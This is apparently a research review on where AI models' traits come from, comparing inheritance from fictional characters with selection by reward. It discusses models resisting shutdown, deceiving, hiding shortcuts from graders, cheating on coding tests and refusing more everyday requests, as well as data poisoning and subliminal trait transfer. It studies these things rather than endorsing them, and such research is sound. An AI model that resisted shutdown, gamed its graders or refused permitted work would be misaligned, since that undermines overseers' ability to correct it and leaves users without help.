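The next alternative explanation doesn't require an overlooked reward. During pretraining and chat training, a network learns to distinguish good answers from bad ones in general. Fine-tuning it on bad medical advice might make it more likely to give bad answers in general. Praising Stalin when asked about dinner guests and recommending fraud when asked about money are both bad answers, so both would become more common even if no person in the training text had done both.

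Soligo, Turner and colleagues give an account of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). According to the summary by Li, Dai and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo's team argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

A small invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the badness of an answer is 3a + b on medical questions and 3a on all others, where a is a general setting that strongly affects every answer and b is a setting that affects only medical ones. Both start at zero, and training adjusts them until medical answers have a badness of 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each setting in proportion to its influence, so a moves three times as fast as b. Training ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which gives answers on every other subject a badness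 of 0.9. The training examples contain only medical questions, so training doesn't correct this. Leaving a at 0 and setting b to 1 would have fit the same examples and confined the damage to medicine.

This notion of badness probably comes partly from text, in which people constantly praise and criticise one another's answers. It may come as much from raters, who reject both dangerous advice and praise of tyrants. In either case, it groups traits that people disapprove of rather than traits that belong to the same character. It is therefore an example of the third hypothesis considered earlier, which the pair of useless traits alone cannot distinguish from inheritance.

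If a single notion of badness caused all emergent misalignment, different bad data sets should change the network in the same way. Li and colleagues tested this by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that these directions were nearly the same in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In OLMo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%.

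The format of the examples seems to matter a lot. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as programming exercises instead of requests for advice, misalignment was about half as common on average. The length of the replies can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but most of the effect came from a difference in length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. This weakens the inference from Wang and colleagues' finding that further training reduces all kinds of misbehaviour together, because traits may also decline together when a model learns to write shorter answers.

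*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests more directly whether badness is what carries over. It measures how far the first step of fine-tuning shifts a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. If badness carried over, worse data should produce a larger shift. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the shift was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for ordinary, harmless chat, and 0.032 for insecure code that the researcher had scrambled so that replies no longer fitted their requests.

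The same experiment compared insecure code with identical code that users had requested for teaching. The unrequested code had a stronger pull for 69% of the 75 groups of test prompts, though the difference was only about 7% of the pull they shared. A stronger pull is expected if models infer something about the speaker. After 375 steps of training, however, the models trained on code for teaching gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on unrequested code. These results fit poorly with an explanation based on general badness and give little support to one based on characters, and they come from a single model.

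Li and colleagues also reject the character explanation, concluding that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. They measured how close the original model's activity on each of 822 user prompts was to its average activity on the training examples. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. On a larger set of prompts, the correlation for four insecure-code models averaged −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.08.

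The correlation varied widely between models. For OLMo, it was almost the same with the instruction to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). For Google's Gemma 3, it was +0.69 with the instruction. Marks and colleagues also describe a distribution of characters that the conversation can shift, so a prompt that resembles the training data should bring out the bad ones more often. Li and colleagues' result counts against a complete switch to one villain, but it counts equally against a general notion of badness, which should also worsen answers to prompts unlike the training data.

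### Bad taste as a test case

Unpopular tastes are a useful test because they harm nobody. Tan and colleagues' experiment with them built on earlier work by Woodruff, who reported in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that GPT-4.1 trained on such tastes gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9% of the time on average.

Woodruff got the idea from models that were already misaligned. Models trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking all tended to like art and music that most people dislike, and they were also more likely to state a preference. Woodruff picked out some of these preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 write more. The connection works in both directions, since training on odd tastes also produces harmful answers.

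In the controls, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, popular tastes led to much less misalignment than unpopular ones, even though the Assistant stated them just as forcefully. In four further data sets, the Assistant could explain its opinions, which varied in strength and popularity. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the Assistant expressed them mildly and gave reasons. So neither having opinions nor stating them bluntly is the main cause.

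General badness might still explain this, even though a fondness for ugly buildings is not a harmful answer. People call it bad taste, and a network might represent bad taste, bad advice and bad politics similarly. One reader of the post suggested something similar, that a model doesn't cleanly separate what one ought to like from what one ought to do. Li and colleagues' measurements fit the suggestion. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the misalignment direction from Woodruff's data had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from bad medical advice. When they turned the tastes into the output of small computer programs, the similarity fell to −0.12.

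An "edgy" character could also explain these results. Another reader compared two people who name an unfashionable band as their favourite. One says it with a smirk, to get a reaction, and might well also say he would invite Hitler to dinner. The other is a little embarrassed and probably just likes the band. The reader proposed several data sets that would distinguish an edgy character from unusual preferences alone. The table lists what each explanation predicts for three of them.

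| Training data | If the model infers a character | If the model learns a general notion of badness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, stated with embarrassment | Little misalignment: the speaker is honest and not provocative | About as much as before: the taste is just as bad |
| Praise of funeral doom metal on a forum for doom metal | Little: the speaker is an ordinary fan | Some: most people dislike the music |
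| Praise of Taylor Swift on the same forum | More: the speaker sounds cheeky | Little: most people like the music |

Woodruff's mild, reasoned data sets are closest to the first row, and they still caused misalignment. This is some evidence for general badness, although a calm person can still be perverse.

The model may also have learned to favour unpopular views rather than bad ones. A third reader noticed that the two usually coincide in these tests and looked for a case where they don't. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked for its own unpopular opinions, said that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. If a model trained on ugly music still said this, it would be favouring unpopular views, whereas if it began to recommend following your passion, it would be favouring bad ones, at least by Claude's standards.

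The clearest evidence for a character would be a companion trait that is neither bad nor unpopular. Film villains, for example, often have refined manners and love opera. If training on bad medical advice made a model fonder of opera, a general notion of badness could not explain it. Nor could it explain the behavior of the model that learned Hitler's harmless biographical details, since nothing in its training answers was bad. Nobody seems to have looked for harmless companion traits in the models that praise dictators, perhaps because the standard tests only measure harm.

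### Preferences that pass through numbers

Two traits can also become connected through the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The best evidence is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes says it loves cats when asked for its favourite animal.

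No character in any novel connects cats with particular three-digit numbers. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, in the version for a teacher that has acquired its preference by fine-tuning, is that the student starts from the same weights. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J be the table that records how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student reduces the squared difference, its first step s is η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is a small step size and Jᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, we multiply it by d:

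d · s = η · |J·d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it. This holds whatever the prompts are about. By imitating the numbers, the student takes on some of the teacher's whole change, including the part about cats. A student with different starting weights has a different table J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that shared weights matter because the student must connect biases with patterns of output in the same way as the teacher. It also points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect, as expected if the signal has no meaning that survives rewording.

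Shared weights help but are not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) repeated the experiment with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They counted how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student, and measured by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own controls.

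| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference, and the OLMo students acquired 5–36%. The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in 12.9% without that prompt,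 not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues did in Pythia.

Subliminal learning can also produce clusters of traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how each student's preference changed for all 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Across 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases, and in 56% a trait from the same group did, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. These traits rise together because the network represents them in similar ways. Emerald and green are close in meaning, so the explanation doesn't require a person who likes both.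 Traits involving dictators and dangerous advice could rise together for the same reason if the network represents them similarly, perhaps because both concern harm.

Hidden patterns in the training data might explain the models that praise dictators. Language models wrote most of that data, so the replies might pass on traits that their content doesn't show. This is unlikely for Woodruff's data, because nobody instructed or trained Claude to be misaligned before it wrote them, and they affected both an OpenAI model and a Qwen model. This evidence isn't decisive, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between unrelated models when the data cover a broad range of subjects.

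Betley, Tan and colleagues' control, in which users ask for insecure code for teaching, is better evidence, because its replies contain the same hidden patterns as those in the main experiment but did not cause broad misalignment. Another test would be to have people rewrite the bad advice in their own words. The praise of dictators should fade along with the original phrasing if it came from subliminal learning, but survive if it was inherited, as long as the advice still implied the same sort of adviser.

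### When characters blur together

Costa and Vicente propose the last rival explanation, persona-model collapse. On this view, a model might praise a dictator because the boundary between the Assistant and the other characters it can write as has weakened. An extremist's opinion could then appear in one reply and a swindler's advice in another, without any one character producing both.

Costa and Vicente measure the damage in two ways, using their role-played moral questionnaire, which is rated from 0 to 5. They call the first measure susceptibility, or S. For each question, they average each character's ratings and compute the standard deviation, or spread, of those averages. If one character averages 1 on a question and another averages 5, the spread for those two is 2. S is the mean spread over all questions.

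The second measure, robustness, concerns repetition. Each character answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the standard deviation of the ten ratings. Robustness is 1 divided by the mean of these deviations:

R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the mean deviation over all characters and questions. If it is 0.1, robustness is 10, and if it rises to 0.4, robustness falls to 2.5.

In the four model families tested, training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average and lowered robustness by 75%. Training on secure code lowered robustness by 60%. This means a character's answers typically varied about four times as much after insecure code and two and a half times as much after secure code. Most of the loss of robustness therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The rise in susceptibility is more specific to the harmful data. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's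 susceptibility rose by 88% after insecure code and 1% after secure code.

The effects were smaller with other training data. Bad medical, financial and sports advice raised susceptibility by 4–16% in two Qwen models, and some of these increases are within the margin of error. A general loss of ability does not seem to explain the changes, since none of the four model families did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test after training on insecure code.

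Higher susceptibility means that the characters' average answers have moved further apart, so it is an odd sign that characters are blurring together. Costa and Vicente explain this by saying that the portrayals have become cruder, as the shift towards ratings of 0 and 5 suggests. Cruder portrayals can exaggerate the differences between characters. Costa and Vicente also looked for blurring inside Qwen3 by estimating how many independent directions the network uses to represent 1,000 characters. At the last layer, the number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Averaged over all layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only about half a percentage point, so the evidence for blurring inside the network is weak.

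Costa and Vicente's strongest evidence against a simple change of character comes from models that answered as themselves. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the ratings for care and fairness fell. After training on insecure code, most models gave high ratings to nearly every moral value, including care and fairness. A villain from the training text shouldn't rate those values highly unless he is lying. Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona feature Wang and colleagues found might also be a sign of failing to maintain any character.

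According to the proposal, collapse and inheritance can both happen in one model, but they should affect characters other than the Assistant differently. If fine-tuning has only replaced the Assistant with a worse character, the network should still be able to write a kind nurse whose answers are as steady and gentle as before. If the network's ability to write characters has deteriorated, the nurse should become erratic too, and the Assistant should admire Gandhi in one reply and Stalin in another with equal fervour.

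Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers to the questionnaire in every role. If the Assistant still came to praise dictators and give harmful advice while the other characters stayed intact, collapse could not be the reason. If protecting the other characters also kept the Assistant from praising dictators, the case for inheritance would be much weaker, unless the extra training had prevented the model from learning the harmful examples.

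## Useful traits that may come from text, and the effect of more reinforcement learning

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins looked useless, but OpenAI traced it to a reward. Conversely, a model could pick up a useful trait, such as avoiding shutdown, from characters in films and novels, and an investigator who saw how useful it was would wrongly attribute it to selection during training.

Avoiding shutdown, seeking power and deceiving people help with so many goals that we would expect selection to produce them all. They are also typical of fictional machines. Marks and colleagues list HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among fiction's bad role models for AI systems. The probability that a model resists being switched off might be 0.4 under inheritance and 0.4 under selection, a likelihood ratio of 1. Finding that the model also lies and gathers resources would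 hardly change the ratio, because HAL and Omohundro's chess robot would both do so.

### The companion test

Researchers can learn more about where a useful trait came from by checking whether it appeared alongside useless traits of the same stock character. A frightened person facing death pleads and becomes incoherent. A machine in a thriller tells humans that they are obsolete and explains its plan to people who could still stop it. An agent that avoids shutdown only because it can't finish its task while switched off has no reason to do any of this, and would instead copy itself, or reassure its operators and wait.

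Suppose a model resists shutdown, and we check whether it also lectures its operators on the inferiority of humans. The probability of the lecture might be 0.5 if the resistance was inherited from a fictional machine and 0.02 if it was selected in training because it was useful. Observing the lecture would then favour inheritance by a ratio of 25, while not observing it would favour selection by a ratio of only about 2 (0.98/0.5).

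Some accompanying traits that seem useless do have a use. Begging, for example, may persuade an operator to relent, so it is a poor choice for the test unless it also occurs where it cannot work, such as in private reasoning that the model has been told nobody reads. The lecture is a better choice because it makes shutdown more likely. Even so, the lecture could have come from films while the resistance to shutdown came from reward. Researchers would have to check that the two depend on each other, for instance by asking the model to write as a gentle nurse and seeing whether both disappear.

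The same test can detect deception that involves no deceitful character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character is lying. To find out which, an investigator could ask in the same conversation who won the 2022 football World Cup, which Bob would not know. Training never rewarded ignorance of football, so that ignorance would be a useless trait that accompanied the trained denial, and it would identify Bob as the source.

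### Panic at the threat of shutdown

Marks and colleagues cite a finding that comes close to a companion test. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a sparse-autoencoder feature for panic activates both when the model is threatened with shutdown and when a text describes people panicking. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents the Assistant with the concepts it uses for characters in text.

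Panic is plausibly a useless trait that accompanies trying to avoid shutdown. A system that wanted to stay switched on would need to recognise the threat and respond to it well, but Gemini's decisions in Pokémon got worse when it expressed panic. A frightened character would both panic and try to escape. The feature therefore suggests that the network treats a threatened Assistant somewhat like a threatened person.

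It is not a full test, because the feature's activity does not show that Haiku resisted shutdown, and the question is where resistance comes from. Selection could also have led the network to use the feature. Fear helps animals survive, and a network rewarded in training for avoiding danger might reuse a concept it already had instead of forming a new one.

Evidence of reused features doesn't by itself show that a model inherited a tendency from text. Claude Opus 4.5 has a feature for holding back one's true thoughts, which becomes active when the model doesn't reveal something it knows and when it reads about characters who conceal their feelings. A model that had learned to conceal things purely because training rewarded it would probably use the same feature, so the network may have inherited only the concept of concealment from text and not the tendency to conceal. Marks and colleagues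 add that reused features may be easier to interpret than features learned in later training, so researchers may overestimate how common they are.

Steering would be more informative. Researchers could subtract the panic feature while threatening a model that resists shutdown, and check that the model still describes the threat correctly. If the resistance faded, that would mean it depends on something like a frightened character. If it continued, the panic would be a by-product, and the resistance could have come from reward or from a calmer character such as HAL.

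### Inherited first, kept because it pays

Text and reward can also contribute in turn. A trait has a mixed origin if the network learned it from characters in pretraining and later training kept it because it raised the score. A simple model of selection shows how this works. Each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds that a reply shows a trait by a fixed factor:

odds after t rounds = starting odds · e^(s·t)

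Here s is positive if the trait raises the score, zero if it has no effect, and negative if it lowers the score. The table uses made-up values of 0.05, 0 and −0.05.

| Trait | Effect on score | Replies at the start | Replies after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a shortcut from the grader | Raises it | 5% | 89% |
| An equally useful trick that characters in text hardly ever use | Raises it | 0.0001% | 0.015% |
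| Fondness for opera | None | 5% | 5% |
| Panicking halfway through a task | Lowers it | 5% | 0.04% |

The shortcut and the rare trick are equally useful, but only the shortcut becomes common. It reaches half of all replies after 59 rounds, while the rare trick would need 276. Reward explains why the model hides shortcuts so often, and text explains why it does that rather than something else that would have earned as much reward. The difference is larger in real training, because a model can't earn reward for a behaviour it never tries. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of cheating that would have scored well, because they never came across them.

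An experiment could test whether flattery comes from both pretraining text and reward by varying each. Researchers would pretrain one model on text with many flatterers and another on text with few, then train one copy of each with a reward for flattery and another copy without it. If reward alone were responsible, both rewarded copies would flatter equally. If both causes contributed, the rewarded copy of the first model would flatter most, at least until the other rewarded copy had trained long enough to catch up.

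A trait can also start in reinforcement learning and reach later models through text. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current assistants play. If raters reward a chatbot for excessive apologies and its replies spread across the web, a later model can learn the apologies in pretraining. The companion test might still find the old chatbot's other mannerisms alongside the apologies. It would then correctly show that the later model inherited the apologies from text, but it would not show that they were in the text because of reward.

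### What heavier training leaves behind

On this simple model, more reinforcement learning should remove useless traits that reduce reward, keep useful ones, and leave free traits roughly where they were. Chance would still move free traits, and so would any connection with a rewarded trait, as happened when the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

A cluster that contains only useful traits may therefore still have come from a character. Suppose heavy training has removed nine in ten of the lectures on human inferiority, whatever their source. The probability of finding one falls from 0.5 to 0.05 under inheritance and from 0.02 to 0.002 under selection. Finding a lecture would still favour inheritance by 25 to 1, but finding none would favour selection by only about 1.05 to 1 (0.998/0.95). An investigator can therefore conclude less from the absence of a useless trait when the model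 has been trained for longer.

Investigators can recover some of the evidence by testing an earlier copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning had removed much of that evidence. They can also look for traits that don't reduce reward, rather than traits that do. For example, a villain's fondness for opera should survive training that eliminates his speeches.

### Three forecasts

How far this process will go is a matter of judgement. Marks and colleagues observe that developers scaled up later training substantially during 2025. They had no intuitive sense that personas became a worse guide to what models do, though they did not measure this. They think the persona account could plausibly remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

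They expect it to last because nearly all later training consists of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as some knowledgeable, decent person might, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit such data. This reason would be weaker if developers trained models on readings from industrial sensors, or trained them to run machinery in hundreds of factories directly. Whether later training can teach anything really new also matters, and they cite conflicting results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

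Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, addressed this question in a comment on the essay. In the scenario, developers first train a helpful, harmless and honest character, then train it to act as an agent, and the agent training eventually uses more computing power than pretraining did. This heavier training distorts the character rather than replacing it with another from the text. For example, "honest" comes to allow convenient phrasing that it once ruled out. Aims such as gathering resources, which the character first adopted in order to be helpful, also become goals in their own right, because the reasoning that justified them takes effort and the character stops doing it.

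Marks replied that he could not tell whether Kokotajlo expected personas to explain less of the system's behaviour or expected the Assistant to become a worse persona. He asked who would hold the new goals. Kokotajlo answered that the Assistant would, but the distinction between the Assistant and the network would by then be breaking down. Marks then suggested an interpretation by analogy with forelimbs, in which something descended from the Assistant would remain but look less and less like any character in the pretraining text.

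The scenario shows how the companion test could fail. Its later system ends up with drives to write working code, spot problems quickly, and gain knowledge and power. All of these are useful, so an auditor looking for useless companion traits would find none and conclude that training had selected the whole cluster, even though the system began as a character.

Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect imitation of text to matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder. A footnote to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists pretraining among the influences that more selection eventually outweighs. They expect these influences to persist to some degree, even in dangerously capable systems, because developers will not optimise behaviour without limit. Accidents early in training may also have lasting effects. For example, if training happens to punish one form of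 cheating at the start, the model may never try a subtler form that would have gone unnoticed.

*RL creates split personas*, a conceptual post with no new experiments, predicts instead that a model with enough reinforcement learning will adopt, in each context, whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there. Such a model could cheat ruthlessly on coding tests and be kind everywhere else. The post also describes a model that pursued reward by harmful and deceptive means when it had reason to think about scoring, but otherwise appeared aligned and showed no sign of classic emergent misalignment. In the interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans makes the compatible suggestion that reward hacking may reflect a motivation that training has not fully integrated into the Assistant's character.

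That model had a useful trait without its usual companions, which is evidence for selection under the companion test. But the evidence is weak if the model's training also discouraged those companions, and reinforcement learning on cheating can produce them, as it did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

If the reward favours traits that belong to one character, more reinforcement learning could strengthen the whole character, including traits that no grader scored, rather than weaken it. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of this idea for good traits.

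Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI chose fifteen traits, among them truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote each conversation by combining a trait with a field, and also wrote criteria for grading the reply. In one conversation, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier but that may not exist. A good reply retracts the claim. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing.

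The trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the standard model. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A narrower version of the experiment gives better evidence about traits that occur together. The researchers trained another model with the 5% drawn only from health conversations and tested it outside health. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations, and scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with the standard model's 0.136. Honesty about code improved even though the added rewards were only for good conduct in health conversations, much as training on bad medical advice leads to misbehaviour on other subjects.

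The change came from the rewards, not just from the conversations. Rewarding the traits improved seven of ten representative evaluations, but none improved significantly when the researchers kept the multi-field conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

Either a conscientious character or a general notion of a good answer would explain these results. The second would be the counterpart of the general badness that might explain emergent misalignment. Good traits also do not always increase together. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but far less than we would expect if a single character determined all the traits.

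Some of the side effects look less like traits a grader would reward. The trained model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model, and on the alignment evaluations refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. The researchers designed the training cases so that a blanket refusal would be a poor reply. A cautious person might turn down more requests, so the everyday refusals could have come with a general increase in caution, without being rewarded themselves. They could equally be a reflex, if hesitant replies tended to score well.

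The trained model also solved 30.5% of the problems on a software-engineering test, compared with 23.4%, although the added conversations replaced ordinary training data. This gain could come from text, since conscientious people check their work, but a model that cheats less during the rest of its training may also learn more from it, which would make honesty useful. The error bars, where shown, reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects.

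The researchers could test whether a model has learned a character or only a general notion of a good answer by looking for harmless habits that nobody graded. A model rewarded only for careful health advice might start to write times on the 24-hour clock or disapprove of late nights, as many nurses do. We would not expect the 24-hour clock if the model had learned only the general notion.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that models learn personas in pretraining, that a little fine-tuning brings one out only shallowly, and that reinforcement learning can entrench it. As evidence, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a comparison model that had received no reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. They acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.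 If they are right about entrenchment, the effect of heavier training depends on whether its rewards fit one character or conflict with it, and the forecasts of Kokotajlo and of Mallen and Shlegeris apply mainly when they conflict.

### The missing measurements

Nobody seems to have published a count of useless traits at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run, which is needed to test these predictions. In the nearest measurement, Moskvoretskii and colleagues took the directions for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour that they had found during OLMo-3's pretraining and added them to three successive versions of the chat model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the rudeness direction. The next stage, in which the model learned to prefer the better of two replies, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy directions. The last stage, reinforcement learning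 on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

This is some evidence that reinforcement learning of that kind does not quickly erase what a network has learned about characters. But the researchers measured how strongly each model responded to a push, not how often it showed the trait without one, and a model could keep the ability to write as a villain without ever using it.

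Marks and colleagues compared an apparently useless tendency before and after later training. They wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. One task was to answer a question about dice, and the other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence with the side that led to the dice question 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

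The preference is useful in the Assistant's own replies, where it leads to refusals, but it has no use in a user's sentence about a coin. So later training added a useless tendency here instead of removing one. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text the model writes, or that the network itself has acquired the preferences. The comparison does not show which part of later training was responsible.

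Researchers could study this directly by saving copies of a model throughout one long reinforcement learning run and counting the traits in each copy that lower the score, don't affect it, or raise it. They could plant the traits beforehand by training the model on stories in which machines that resist shutdown also love opera and panic under pressure. If they then rewarded the model for staying switched on, the panic should fade and the resistance should grow. The love of opera should last longer than the panic, and would be the clearest remaining sign that the resistance came from the stories.
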